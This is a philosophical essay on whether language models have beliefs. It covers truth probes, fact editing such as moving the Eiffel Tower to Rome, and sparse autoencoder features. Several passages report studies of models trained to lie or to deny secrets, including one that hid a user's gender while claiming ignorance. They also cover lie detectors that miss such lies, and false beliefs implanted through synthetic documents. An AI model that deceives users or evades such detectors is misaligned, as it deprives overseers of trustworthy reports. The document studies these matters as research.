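Most of this supports the evidential claim that researchers need to study much of the system before they can call a signal a belief, and only some of it bears on the constitutive claim. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, because a scattered signal would be hard to find and read. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would still, in some sense, have beliefs. Coherence is more plausibly part of what makes a state a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point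 out that for Davidson and Lewis, who developed radical interpretation, a state counts as a belief only if it fits with other beliefs.

No direction found so far clearly does well on all four. Marks and Tegmark provide the best-known evidence for use. They asked a model whether statements were true or false and shifted its answers by moving its activations along their direction, but this is a narrow task. Ying and colleagues tried a wider test with 1,024 factual questions on Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing the activations along domain-specific directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered them by about 7%.

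The general direction therefore did best on uniformity but badly on use. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may be only a mixture of the specific directions, one that a probe can read but the model doesn't use as a unit. The effects are small, though, and Ying and colleagues note that all the questions were factual, which favoured the specific directions trained on facts.

### Why a board state is not a truth direction

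The Othello probes predicted what was on each square. Nobody gave the network a statement such as "D5 is black" to test whether some signal marked it as true. A network could represent that D5 is black without having any signal for truth, just as someone can notice that it is raining without thinking about the sentence "It is raining". *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) therefore treats two different findings as one when it describes the probes as early evidence for a truth direction.

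The evidence is also stronger in the Othello case. The rules determine which predictions should change when a researcher edits D5, and those predictions did change. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that testing whether a model uses a belief is much harder, because nobody has a good account of everything the model does with its beliefs. They think accuracy and use correspond fairly closely to Harding's conditions of information and use, but coherence and uniformity have no counterpart among those conditions. So the success of the Othello edits doesn't help show that language models have beliefs, and the failures of truth probes aren't evidence against the claim that the Othello model represents the board.

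### Belief, acceptance and popular opinion

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a signal could meet all four requirements and still not be a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. Suppose a woman finds a mushroom that she is fairly sure is edible. She would call it edible in a quiz, but when she makes lunch she treats it as poisonous because more is at stake. Her belief stays the same because it depends on the evidence, which hasn't changed.

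Acceptances guide behaviour, can be mostly accurate and coherent, and can cover many subjects. A probe trained on labelled statements cannot distinguish them from beliefs, because its training data never separates the two. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe a model's behaviour in many contexts.

A signal labeled "true" may track popular opinion instead of truth. In the usual datasets, almost all true statements are widely believed and almost all false ones are widely rejected, so the two kinds of signal would look the same.

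This second worry is easier to test. Researchers could run the probe on popular mistakes, such as the belief that bulls hate the colour red, and on truths that would surprise most people. If its readings follow the facts rather than popular opinion, it isn't detecting popularity. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on one-step sums and found that it separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. This is slight evidence against the popularity explanation, because few people have ever held an opinion about whether 37 + 15 = 52, though most would agree if asked. It is harder to rule out that a probe detects what experts believe, because researchers also rely on experts for their labels.

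To separate belief from acceptance, an experiment would have to vary the evidence and the stakes independently. For example, a user could give a model either a good or a poor description of a mushroom, and could want either to win a quiz or to cook the mushroom for dinner. A probe would then measure the model's response to "This mushroom is edible". A signal for belief should depend on the description but not on the user's goal, while a signal for acceptance should be lower when the user plans to cook the mushroom.

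The researchers could also test this by intervening on the signal. Raising a belief signal should affect both the quiz answer and the cooking advice, whereas raising an acceptance tied to cooking should affect only the advice. They would need to train the probe on prompts of both kinds, since changes in wording can move the truth direction. Even then, the result might not persuade philosophers who think that one person can hold different beliefs in different contexts.

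The closest existing experiment varies the role a model plays. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They then measured the truth scores of false claims these people would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also wrote each claim into the model's side of a conversation and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

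The table compares three kinds of fine-tuning. Role-play training used 300 answers in the character's voice. Character training was more extensive: it used a written description of the character's outlook and had the model practise describing itself. The last row shows a model with emergent misalignment, a broad tendency towards harmful behaviour that can appear after narrow training on bad examples. The claims used for this model were different, and the largest rise was for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people behind them.

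| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim when challenged | Used the claim in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The role-play model nearly always identified itself as the character, but its truth scores hardly rose and it usually gave up the claims when challenged. This looks much more like playing along than believing. So a probe can help draw the distinction that Friedman and Duede care about if it is combined with tests of behaviour, which is roughly what they recommend.

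But the truth score doesn't always match the behaviour. The character-trained model defended its claims slightly more often than the misaligned one, although its truth score rose less than half as much. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes might instead track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear. And they didn't vary the stakes, so their results can't rule out that the truth score measures a stable kind of acceptance.

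### Whether a partial belief is enough for monitoring

A safety team may only need a signal that helps it catch a model that is misleading people, whether or not the signal is a belief in the full sense. Since Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for belief can be met to different degrees, the team could also say that the model has something partly like a belief and leave the remaining philosophical questions open.

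Chalmers discusses credence, which is a degree of confidence, such as thinking there is a one in four chance of rain. A state can fully qualify as a credence of 25%, which is different from only partly playing the role of a belief. A probe's output of 25% doesn't establish either, because it may just mean that a quarter of the training statements with similar activations were true. A probe with only two labels must also give a reading for statements the model has no view on. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes using more than two classes.

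*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among many, even if they detect only something that correlates with lying. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability of at least 95%". The reply about monitoring works for the weak hope, but a safety case that relies on the strong hope requires the signal to be about what the model believes.

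Even a good probe may be of limited use. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the general direction from Bürger and colleagues' method to score true and false statements in 15 fine-tuned models. The AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00, but with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the median probe detected only half of the cases it should have detected. A lie detector with the same rates, checking 10,000 answers of which 100 were lies, would catch 50 lies and raise 99 false alarms. Such a detector would be useful for choosing which answers to investigate, but not for deciding whether any particular answer is a lie.

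Lie detectors can also perform much worse on new kinds of lies. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a secret and deny it. One model wrote in its private reasoning that the user was female and used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but claimed not to know the user's gender. The team tested two kinds of activation probe and a detector based on output probabilities. On ordinary models prompted to lie, the typical balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers) was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models with secrets, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing would score 0.50.

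Simpler methods are competitive with truth directions. Another AI model scored 0.82 on the models with secrets by reading their private reasoning. Anthropic reported in 2025 that asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even for models the company had fine-tuned to lie.

The high score for reading the models' private reasoning is partly an artefact, because Cooney and colleagues used the same reasoning as evidence of what the models believed when checking that they were lying. The researchers call this a form of circularity, since establishing that a model secretly believes something is already a kind of lie detection. It limits the tests to lies that researchers can detect in some other way, but they would most like a probe for the lies they can't otherwise detect.

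## An edited fact that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Researchers can also study a model's beliefs by changing one and seeing what else changes. Chalmers describes a well-known example. The language model GPT-J completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After researchers edited the model, it answered "Rome", and it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

The edit changed the model's weights, which stay the same from one input to the next, whereas the Othello edits changed activations. Chalmers thinks weights are the right place to look for most beliefs. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they sleep, and a network would encode beliefs like that in its weights and its current judgements in its activations.

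### Tracing a fact through the network

The method behind the edit comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They began by looking for the place in a network where it recalls a fact, using a technique they call causal tracing. It involves running the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all of its activations.
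2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the words "The Space Needle". The model loses information about which building the prompt concerns, so it will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model finish. They repeat this for every token and layer.

The effect of an activation is the amount of probability that it brings back:

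effect = p(Seattle, with noise and the activation restored) − p(Seattle, with noise)

In one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a single activation raised it to 0.401, that activation's effect would be 0.4.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect seemed to come from the MLPs, small networks inside each layer that process one token at a time. Restoring their output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads.

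The location is surprising because the activation at "Needle" can't reflect the later words "is in downtown", which determine what fact is needed. Meng and colleagues propose that the middle MLPs retrieve various properties of the subject, and that attention heads in later layers copy the information to the end of the prompt. If so, the activation at "Needle" doesn't single out the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and the same activation would help the model produce a different fact if the prompt ended differently.

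### Writing a new fact into the weights

To test this account, Meng and colleagues tried to overwrite single facts. They treat part of an MLP as a memory in which a matrix W turns a key k, a list of numbers that identifies the subject, into a value Wk that carries the subject's properties. To move the Eiffel Tower, one finds its key k\*, searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Rome", and changes W so that it gives v\* for k\*:

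W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and including it reduces interference with other memories. Without C, the output for any other key k would change by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\* · k) / (k\* · k\*)

Suppose each key has only two numbers, and the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8) and Mozart's is (0, 1). The edit then changes the output for the Eiffel Tower by the full amount, the Louvre by 60% of that amount, and Mozart not at all. So the edit also affects subjects with similar keys, whether or not moving the tower implies anything about them.

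Meng and colleagues tested their method, Rank-One Model Editing, on 7,500 false facts. They counted how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and how often it still gave the old answer a higher probability for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rewording | Old answer preferred for similar subjects |
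|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Rank-one editing | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

Rank-one editing is the only method in the table that does well in all three columns. But the rewordings kept the subject's name unchanged, so the 96.4% doesn't show that an edit to "the Eiffel Tower" would carry over to "la tour Eiffel".

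### What follows from the edit and what doesn't

The travel advice suggests that the edit did more than swap one word for another. Meng and colleagues saw something similar when they edited GPT-2 XL to say that Pierre Curie, a physicist, worked in medicine. The model then wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It made up these details to fit the edit, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models invent plausible facts in this way.

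The edit also fails in cases where a person's belief would not. Chalmers reports that the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". He adds that such edits seem more sensitive to words than to concepts, and that "cheese" and "fromage" are handled quite separately. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an edit works in only one direction. They say the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The formula suggests that this is because a prompt that begins with Rome looks up the key for Rome, while the edit was made to the value stored under the key for the Eiffel Tower.

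*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark to test more systematically whether an edit also updates related facts. If the tower is in Rome, for example, it is also in Italy. The leading editing methods often failed to update such facts consistently. Edits can also change facts they should leave alone, much as in the example of the Louvre. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes these unintended changes mainly to correlations in activation space.

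High scores on short prompts are not enough to tell how well an edit has spread. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues evaluated longer passages written by edited models. The results had very little relationship with those of the usual tests, which cover only the next few tokens.

### Whether tracing finds the place to edit

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. To check this for individual facts, Hase and colleagues traced 652 of them in GPT-J and found that many seemed to lie outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing. They then edited each fact at several layers and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

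If tracing finds the right place, edits should work best at the layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, the default for rank-one editing in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

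Edits at layer 6 scored 99% on average, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success and other editing methods. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, where knowing the location ought to help more. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, where it explained about 3% more of the variation.

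Their explanation is that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. This fits a conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any of the middle layers could store a given fact. It also means that a successful edit at layer 6 doesn't show that the old fact was stored there, because an edit can give the model a new vehicle for "Rome" without anyone having found the vehicle for "Paris".

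### Implanting facts more deeply

More recently, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model really believes an implanted fact. In *Believe It or Not*, they measure what they call belief depth by testing whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for things it already knew.

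One of their 24 false facts is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model uses this fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on baking temperature only indirectly, because hotter ovens may wear out sooner. They also challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false and asking for its real opinion, or by having another model argue with it over four turns.

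They compared three ways of implanting facts in Llama 3.3 70B. Prompting gives the model a persuasive instruction that presents the fact as true. AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of rank-one editing, edits the model directly. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents from a world where the fact is true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

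| Method | Uses the fact in related tasks | Keeps to it when challenged | Ordinary truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | usually | often gives it up | usually reads it as true |
| Direct editing | usually not | does badly | does badly |
| Synthetic documents | usually | usually, unless the fact is absurd | usually reads it as true |

Truth probes can miss differences in how firmly a model holds a fact. An ordinary probe gave much the same result for the prompted model as for the model trained on documents, but the prompted model abandoned the fact much more quickly. This looks like the difference between accepting something for a purpose and believing it.

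Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. It detected most of the falsehoods, but among those implanted with synthetic documents, it missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words for surprise, and the probe may have picked up on that, so detecting a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it.

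The documents describe a whole world, including reasons for the false fact and some of its consequences, so the training may have taught parts of the pattern directly. The comparison therefore isn't quite a test of whether one belief spreads by itself. Slocum and colleagues gave the direct editing method the same description, broken into single-sentence edits, but these often changed one aspect or consequence of the fact without producing a coherent belief. Training on paraphrases of the description also generalised less well than training on the more varied documents. Teaching a good deal of what surrounds a belief seems to help implant it securely.

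### Is it the belief that the tower is in Rome?

According to holism about belief, the edited GPT-J does not believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Believing this involves being ready to infer that Rome has a famous tower, that visitors to Paris won't find it there, and so on, and the edited state supports too few of these inferences. GPT-J may instead have a habit of connecting the words "Eiffel Tower" with Rome, which is enough for travel advice.

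But a holist has to say which inferences help determine a belief's content. If all of them do, hardly any two people share a belief about the tower, since a structural engineer will draw conclusions from its location that a tourist won't. If only some do, the holist should have a reason to include the inference from the tower to Rome's landmarks and leave out the one about soil.

It also isn't clear what should follow from a false fact. Perhaps someone moved the tower to Rome, in which case Gustave Eiffel still built it for Paris, or perhaps it was always in Rome. Slocum and colleagues face the same problem with another of their false facts, that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which might change the length of the year unless something else kept it the same. They therefore describe the false world in detail. A researcher who edits one sentence provides no such description, so some apparent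 failures of the edit to spread may be reasonable guesses about a strange situation.

The failure in reverse is more serious, because "the tower is in Rome" and "Rome has the tower" describe the same situation. I would expect a state that represented the situation to support both. A moderate holist can therefore deny that the edited state is a full belief without requiring it to support every inference. On Chalmers's reading, too, the method hasn't revealed a robust representation of the proposition.

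The edited state can have content even though it fails as a belief. Later layers use it to produce "Rome" in several kinds of sentence about the tower. A consumer-based account, which ties a state's content to how other parts of the system use it, could count this as a crude association between a landmark and a city. The case therefore supports holism about what makes a state a belief more strongly than holism about content in general.

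### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument

Holism makes it hard to isolate a belief from related ones, but the ordinary idea of belief also requires beliefs to be somewhat independent. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give the example of Henry, who could forget during a nap that his car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else. He couldn't have had this belief without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators, but once he knows about those, he can gain or lose it on its own.

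Beliefs also seem to act separately. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He could have relied on either belief or on both, and we assume there is a fact about which he used. Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for this view of beliefs as functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause other beliefs and behaviour.

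They then built a small network that doesn't seem to fit the picture. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and it learned to classify 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs" as true or false. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which it had never seen. But each weight helped to store many of the sentences, and many weights contributed to every answer. When they trained another network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", the two networks differed throughout, and no part of the second corresponded to the extra sentence.

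Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used "Dogs have fur" on a particular occasion. If human memory works the same way, they argue, there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. They don't claim that human memory does work this way. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* describes this as the most widely debated argument from such networks against the existence of beliefs.

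Language models have shown that networks like this can store thousands of facts, which some critics doubted. Other critics suggested that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues reply that people hold beliefs for years, such as the belief that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. A critic can answer that the belief is the lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues respond that the same weights underlie all of these dispositions, so one can't be active while another is idle.

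An interpretationist can reject the argument by denying that beliefs have to be separate internal states. But then there may be no fact about which belief led Clouseau to his conclusion, if his behaviour would have been the same either way.

The most important objection here is that the network might store its sentences separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and leave the others alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding this kind of storage in the network would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on their critics.

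Fact editing partly meets that burden. A rank-one edit changes one fact while mostly preserving similar ones. *But is it really in Rome?* (Thibodeau, 2022) notes that the method could handle only about ten edits before the model's performance degraded, though a later version that spreads each edit over several layers can handle thousands. However, the results of Hase and colleagues weaken this reply. An edit may override an old fact without removing it from wherever it was, so adding a separable fact doesn't show that the facts from ordinary training were separable too.

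Causal tracing suggests a more direct test. Suppose a language model has learned that the hotel is closed and the train isn't running, and outputs that the butler is lying. A researcher could add noise to the hotel's name and, separately, to the train's. If only the noise in the hotel's name changed the answer, it would be reasonable to say that the model had used the fact about the hotel. If neither changed the answer, the researcher could corrupt both names and restore the original activations for one name at a time. That would show which fact was sufficient for the conclusion, but perhaps not which one the model had used.

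### Are human beliefs any less fragmented?

One could object that the edited GPT-J may still have a belief about where the Eiffel Tower is, since people also fail to connect their beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues say that someone can believe for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and still search for them in the bedroom. They cite the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who observed that such absent-mindedness is common and sometimes disastrous. If the person searching the bedroom still has the belief about the keys, one missing inference isn't enough to show that GPT-J lacks the belief about the tower.

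This is a good objection to a strict holist, but the two failures are different. The person looking for the keys can usually make the connection and just didn't this time. If asked where the keys are, the person will probably remember and go to the kitchen. In GPT-J, the edit never changed what the model retrieves for Rome, so the failure should recur whenever a prompt starts from Rome.

Some human failures are just as regular, though. A student of French may know at once that "fromage" means cheese but struggle to produce the word when asked for the French for cheese. We would still say that she knows what "fromage" means, because she can use the knowledge in other ways and will recognise the connection when someone points it out. A failure in one direction alone is therefore weak evidence against a belief. It is much stronger evidence when the edit also works only with certain wordings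 and leaves related facts unchanged.

The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on documents are closer to the human case. They usually applied the implanted facts in unfamiliar tasks, and they often argued back when another model pointed out contradictions. But the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems and then identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. A person who did this might be absent-minded, or might have used the law only because the problems seemed to call for it. One could test which explanation fits the model by showing it both answers and checking whether it revises either one, and whether the revision lasts when it gets the next problem in a new conversation with no reminder.

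## The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to turn a network's activations into a long list of signals, and only then try to find out what each signal responds to. The signal for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a list like this. By contrast, the researchers who edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the teams that trained probes for truth and for Othello discs, chose their targets in advance.

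The evidence is mixed on whether each feature on the list has its own meaning, like a word in a dictionary, with an activation's content being just the sum of the features in it. On this view, the bridge signal would be about the bridge whatever else was on the list. Part of the evidence against it is that a different autoencoder would have given a different list.

### More features than neurons

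Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes the model harder to interpret than if one neuron responded only to bridges and another only to cheese. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network has more features than neurons and so stores features as directions that aren't at right angles to each other. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, notes that activating one feature therefore also activates others to a lesser extent.

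Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to keep track of three subjects. It can space three directions evenly around a circle:

bridges = (1, 0), cheese = (−0.5, 0.87), chess = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about bridges produces the activation (1, 0). Reading each feature as a weighted sum of the activation's entries gives 1 for bridges and −0.5 for both cheese and chess, so a network that ignores negative readings correctly detects only bridges. A text about bridges and cheese produces (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5 for bridges, 0.5 for cheese and −1 for chess. The network still detects the right two features, but at half strength. A text about all three subjects produces (0, 0) because the directions cancel out, and a text about none of them produces the same activation. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once.

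### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It takes an activation h and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z gives a strength for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The output ĥ is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

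loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, weighted by α. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy its input without separating it into features.

For example, suppose a text about the Golden Gate Bridge produces the activation (3, 4), the constant is zero and α is 0.1. One autoencoder has the directions (1, 0) for bridges and (0, 1) for San Francisco. Another has a single direction, (0.6, 0.8), for the Golden Gate Bridge.

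| Features used | Strengths | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges and San Francisco | 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bridges only | 3 | 16 | 0.3 | 16.3 |

Training will favour the Golden Gate Bridge feature if the autoencoder has room for it, even if the later layers of the network always use "bridge" and "San Francisco" separately. This is because the autoencoder's loss depends only on the activations, not on what the network does with them. So on any theory that ties a signal's content to its use, finding a feature with an autoencoder is not enough to establish the feature's content.

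### What activated the bridge feature

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic used this method to find 4,096 features in a tiny one-layer model. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the leading language models. Chalmers reports that their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at once. The activations had more than 10,000 entries, but the exact number is a trade secret. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, although Claude did the interpreting. The list also had odd gaps. For example, only slightly more than half of London's 32 boroughs had their own feature.

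The bridge feature responded to the bridge's name in several languages, to pictures of it, and to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". But a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would respond to all of those too. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Templeton and colleagues therefore also tested whether the feature was specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. They found that its strongest activations occurred only when the bridge was present, though it could respond weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco sights.

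The name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" may describe only these strong activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the test for specificity, because strong activations could be rare and weak ones common. A comment under the post suggests ignoring activations below about half of the maximum. That makes the feature easier to name, but it leaves out part of what the signal does if later layers respond to the weak activations.

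### What turning it up did

The best-known result came from holding the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally replied that it was an AI and didn't have one. With the feature turned up, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its beautiful orange colour and its suspension cables. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to the altered model.

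This is good evidence that the direction is connected to the Golden Gate Bridge in particular, since Claude didn't claim to be the Brooklyn Bridge. It is weaker evidence about the feature's role in ordinary use. Grindrod points out that steering pushes features to strengths they would never normally reach and often makes the model produce nonsense. Also, a signal that a text mentions a bridge gives no reason to expect the model to say that it is that bridge.

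A more informative test would keep the feature at normal strengths and check a specific prediction. *Mechanistic Indicators* suggests that the feature helps Claude answer questions such as "What's the orange bridge in SF called?" If so, switching it off should make Claude worse at naming this bridge, but should not affect its knowledge that bridges cross water or its ability to name the Brooklyn Bridge. Turning the feature up by a factor of ten can't show whether this prediction is true.

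### Flattery without the concept of flattery

Templeton and colleagues also found several features related to sycophancy, including one for sycophantic praise. Chalmers doubts that a feature like this has to be a concept. It is active when the model is being sycophantic, but one can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept. For example, a five-year-old might call her grandmother the best cook in the world just because she wants another biscuit. Chalmers prefers to call interpretable units simply features. Some may correspond to concepts, some to whole propositions, and some to properties of the system's own behaviour.

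The two readings make different predictions. Suppose Claude reads a novel in which a courtier flatters the king. If the feature is a concept of sycophancy, it should be active. If it only marks Claude's own behaviour, it should stay low until Claude itself flatters someone, for example by praising a user's bad poem. Steering could also help distinguish the readings. Turning up the bridge feature made Claude talk about the bridge, so turning up a concept of sycophancy should make Claude talk about sycophancy, while turning up a marker of the behaviour should only make it flatter people.

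A feature that merely causes flattery might have no content. It would be like the instruction that Cummins's third chess program executed but did not represent.

Even when features clearly are concepts, a list of the active ones doesn't show what the system is representing unless it also records how the concepts combine. Chalmers notes that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

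### Building meanings out of features

Grindrod calls the picture of features as separate units of meaning the feature composition view. On this view, the meaning of "king" might consist of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, each to some degree. The view fits a 2013 finding that, in a small language model, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". It also offers an account of how context changes a word's meaning. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model could remove *ferocious* and *dangerous* from "lion" and add *cuddly*. Researchers have since traced circuits made of features, which suggests that features affect what the model does.

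Grindrod argues by analogy that the view doesn't follow from the fact that an autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding features together. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips will be identical, and someone could rebuild a lot of words from a modest stock of them. But the strips would reflect ink and fonts, and no strip would be part of a word's meaning. Features are better candidates for parts of meanings because people can interpret them, so the question is whether they look like such parts.

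Grindrod examines the features for "growing" in a line from *Moby Dick*, "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". He chose the example because it was unusually clean. Only four features in the 2023 one-layer model were noticeably active:

| What the feature responds to | Strength, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|
| "Grow", "grown" and related forms | 45% |
| Words that suggest "me", "myself" or "I" will follow | 15% |
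| Words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| Verbs to do with the human body | 8% |

The four features fit the sentence well, but the first already contains nearly all of the meaning of "growing", and the others mostly describe its grammar and surroundings. They don't break growth down into simpler ideas, as one might break "bachelor" down into "unmarried" and "man". A random sample of features from a more recent model, Gemma 2 2B, looks even less like a set of basic meanings. It includes roofing materials, air conditioning, a keyword in computer code, and aviation regulations.

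The penalty in the loss function explains some of this. A small autoencoder might have five features: *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*. A blue square would activate two of them. A larger autoencoder has room for six features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square would activate only one. This lowers the penalty, as a single Golden Gate Bridge feature did in the earlier example. The penalty can also distort general features. If an autoencoder has a feature for the name "Lily", it may replace a feature for women's names with one for women's names other than Lily, so that the two are never active together. An autoencoder designed to keep some of its features general can reduce both problems, but Grindrod finds that its features still don't look like basic meanings.

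Another result challenges the idea that words' representations are sums of shared parts. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, compared words in different grammatical roles, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They averaged a model's activations for "walk" as a verb, then subtracted what "walk" has in common across its uses and what verbs have in common with each other. All six language models they tested had a remainder, which grew from layer to layer. They also trained small networks on artificial languages. Even when a language contained nothing specific to any combination of word and class, the more flexible networks often developed a small remainder, about 0.6% of the representation in the widest ones.

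Houghton and colleagues describe the remainder as holistic, but it concerns one word in one role, so it doesn't show that the word's meaning depends on all other words. A defender of the feature composition view could also add a feature for "walk as a verb". But with enough such additions, the list of features becomes longer than the list of words it was supposed to explain.

### Different autoencoders, different features

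If features were the network's own units of meaning, different autoencoders should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders provide a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down. They took features from a larger autoencoder and inserted them into a smaller one. Some could replace features that behaved similarly, but others improved the smaller autoencoder's performance, which means its list had been incomplete.

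Leask and colleagues then checked whether the larger list was any closer to the basic units by training a second autoencoder on its feature directions. Many features turned out to be combinations of features from a smaller autoencoder. So although the large list includes things the small one leaves out, it also contains compounds. They suggest choosing whatever size suits the task. Grindrod considers their argument somewhat preliminary because it relies on only two autoencoders.

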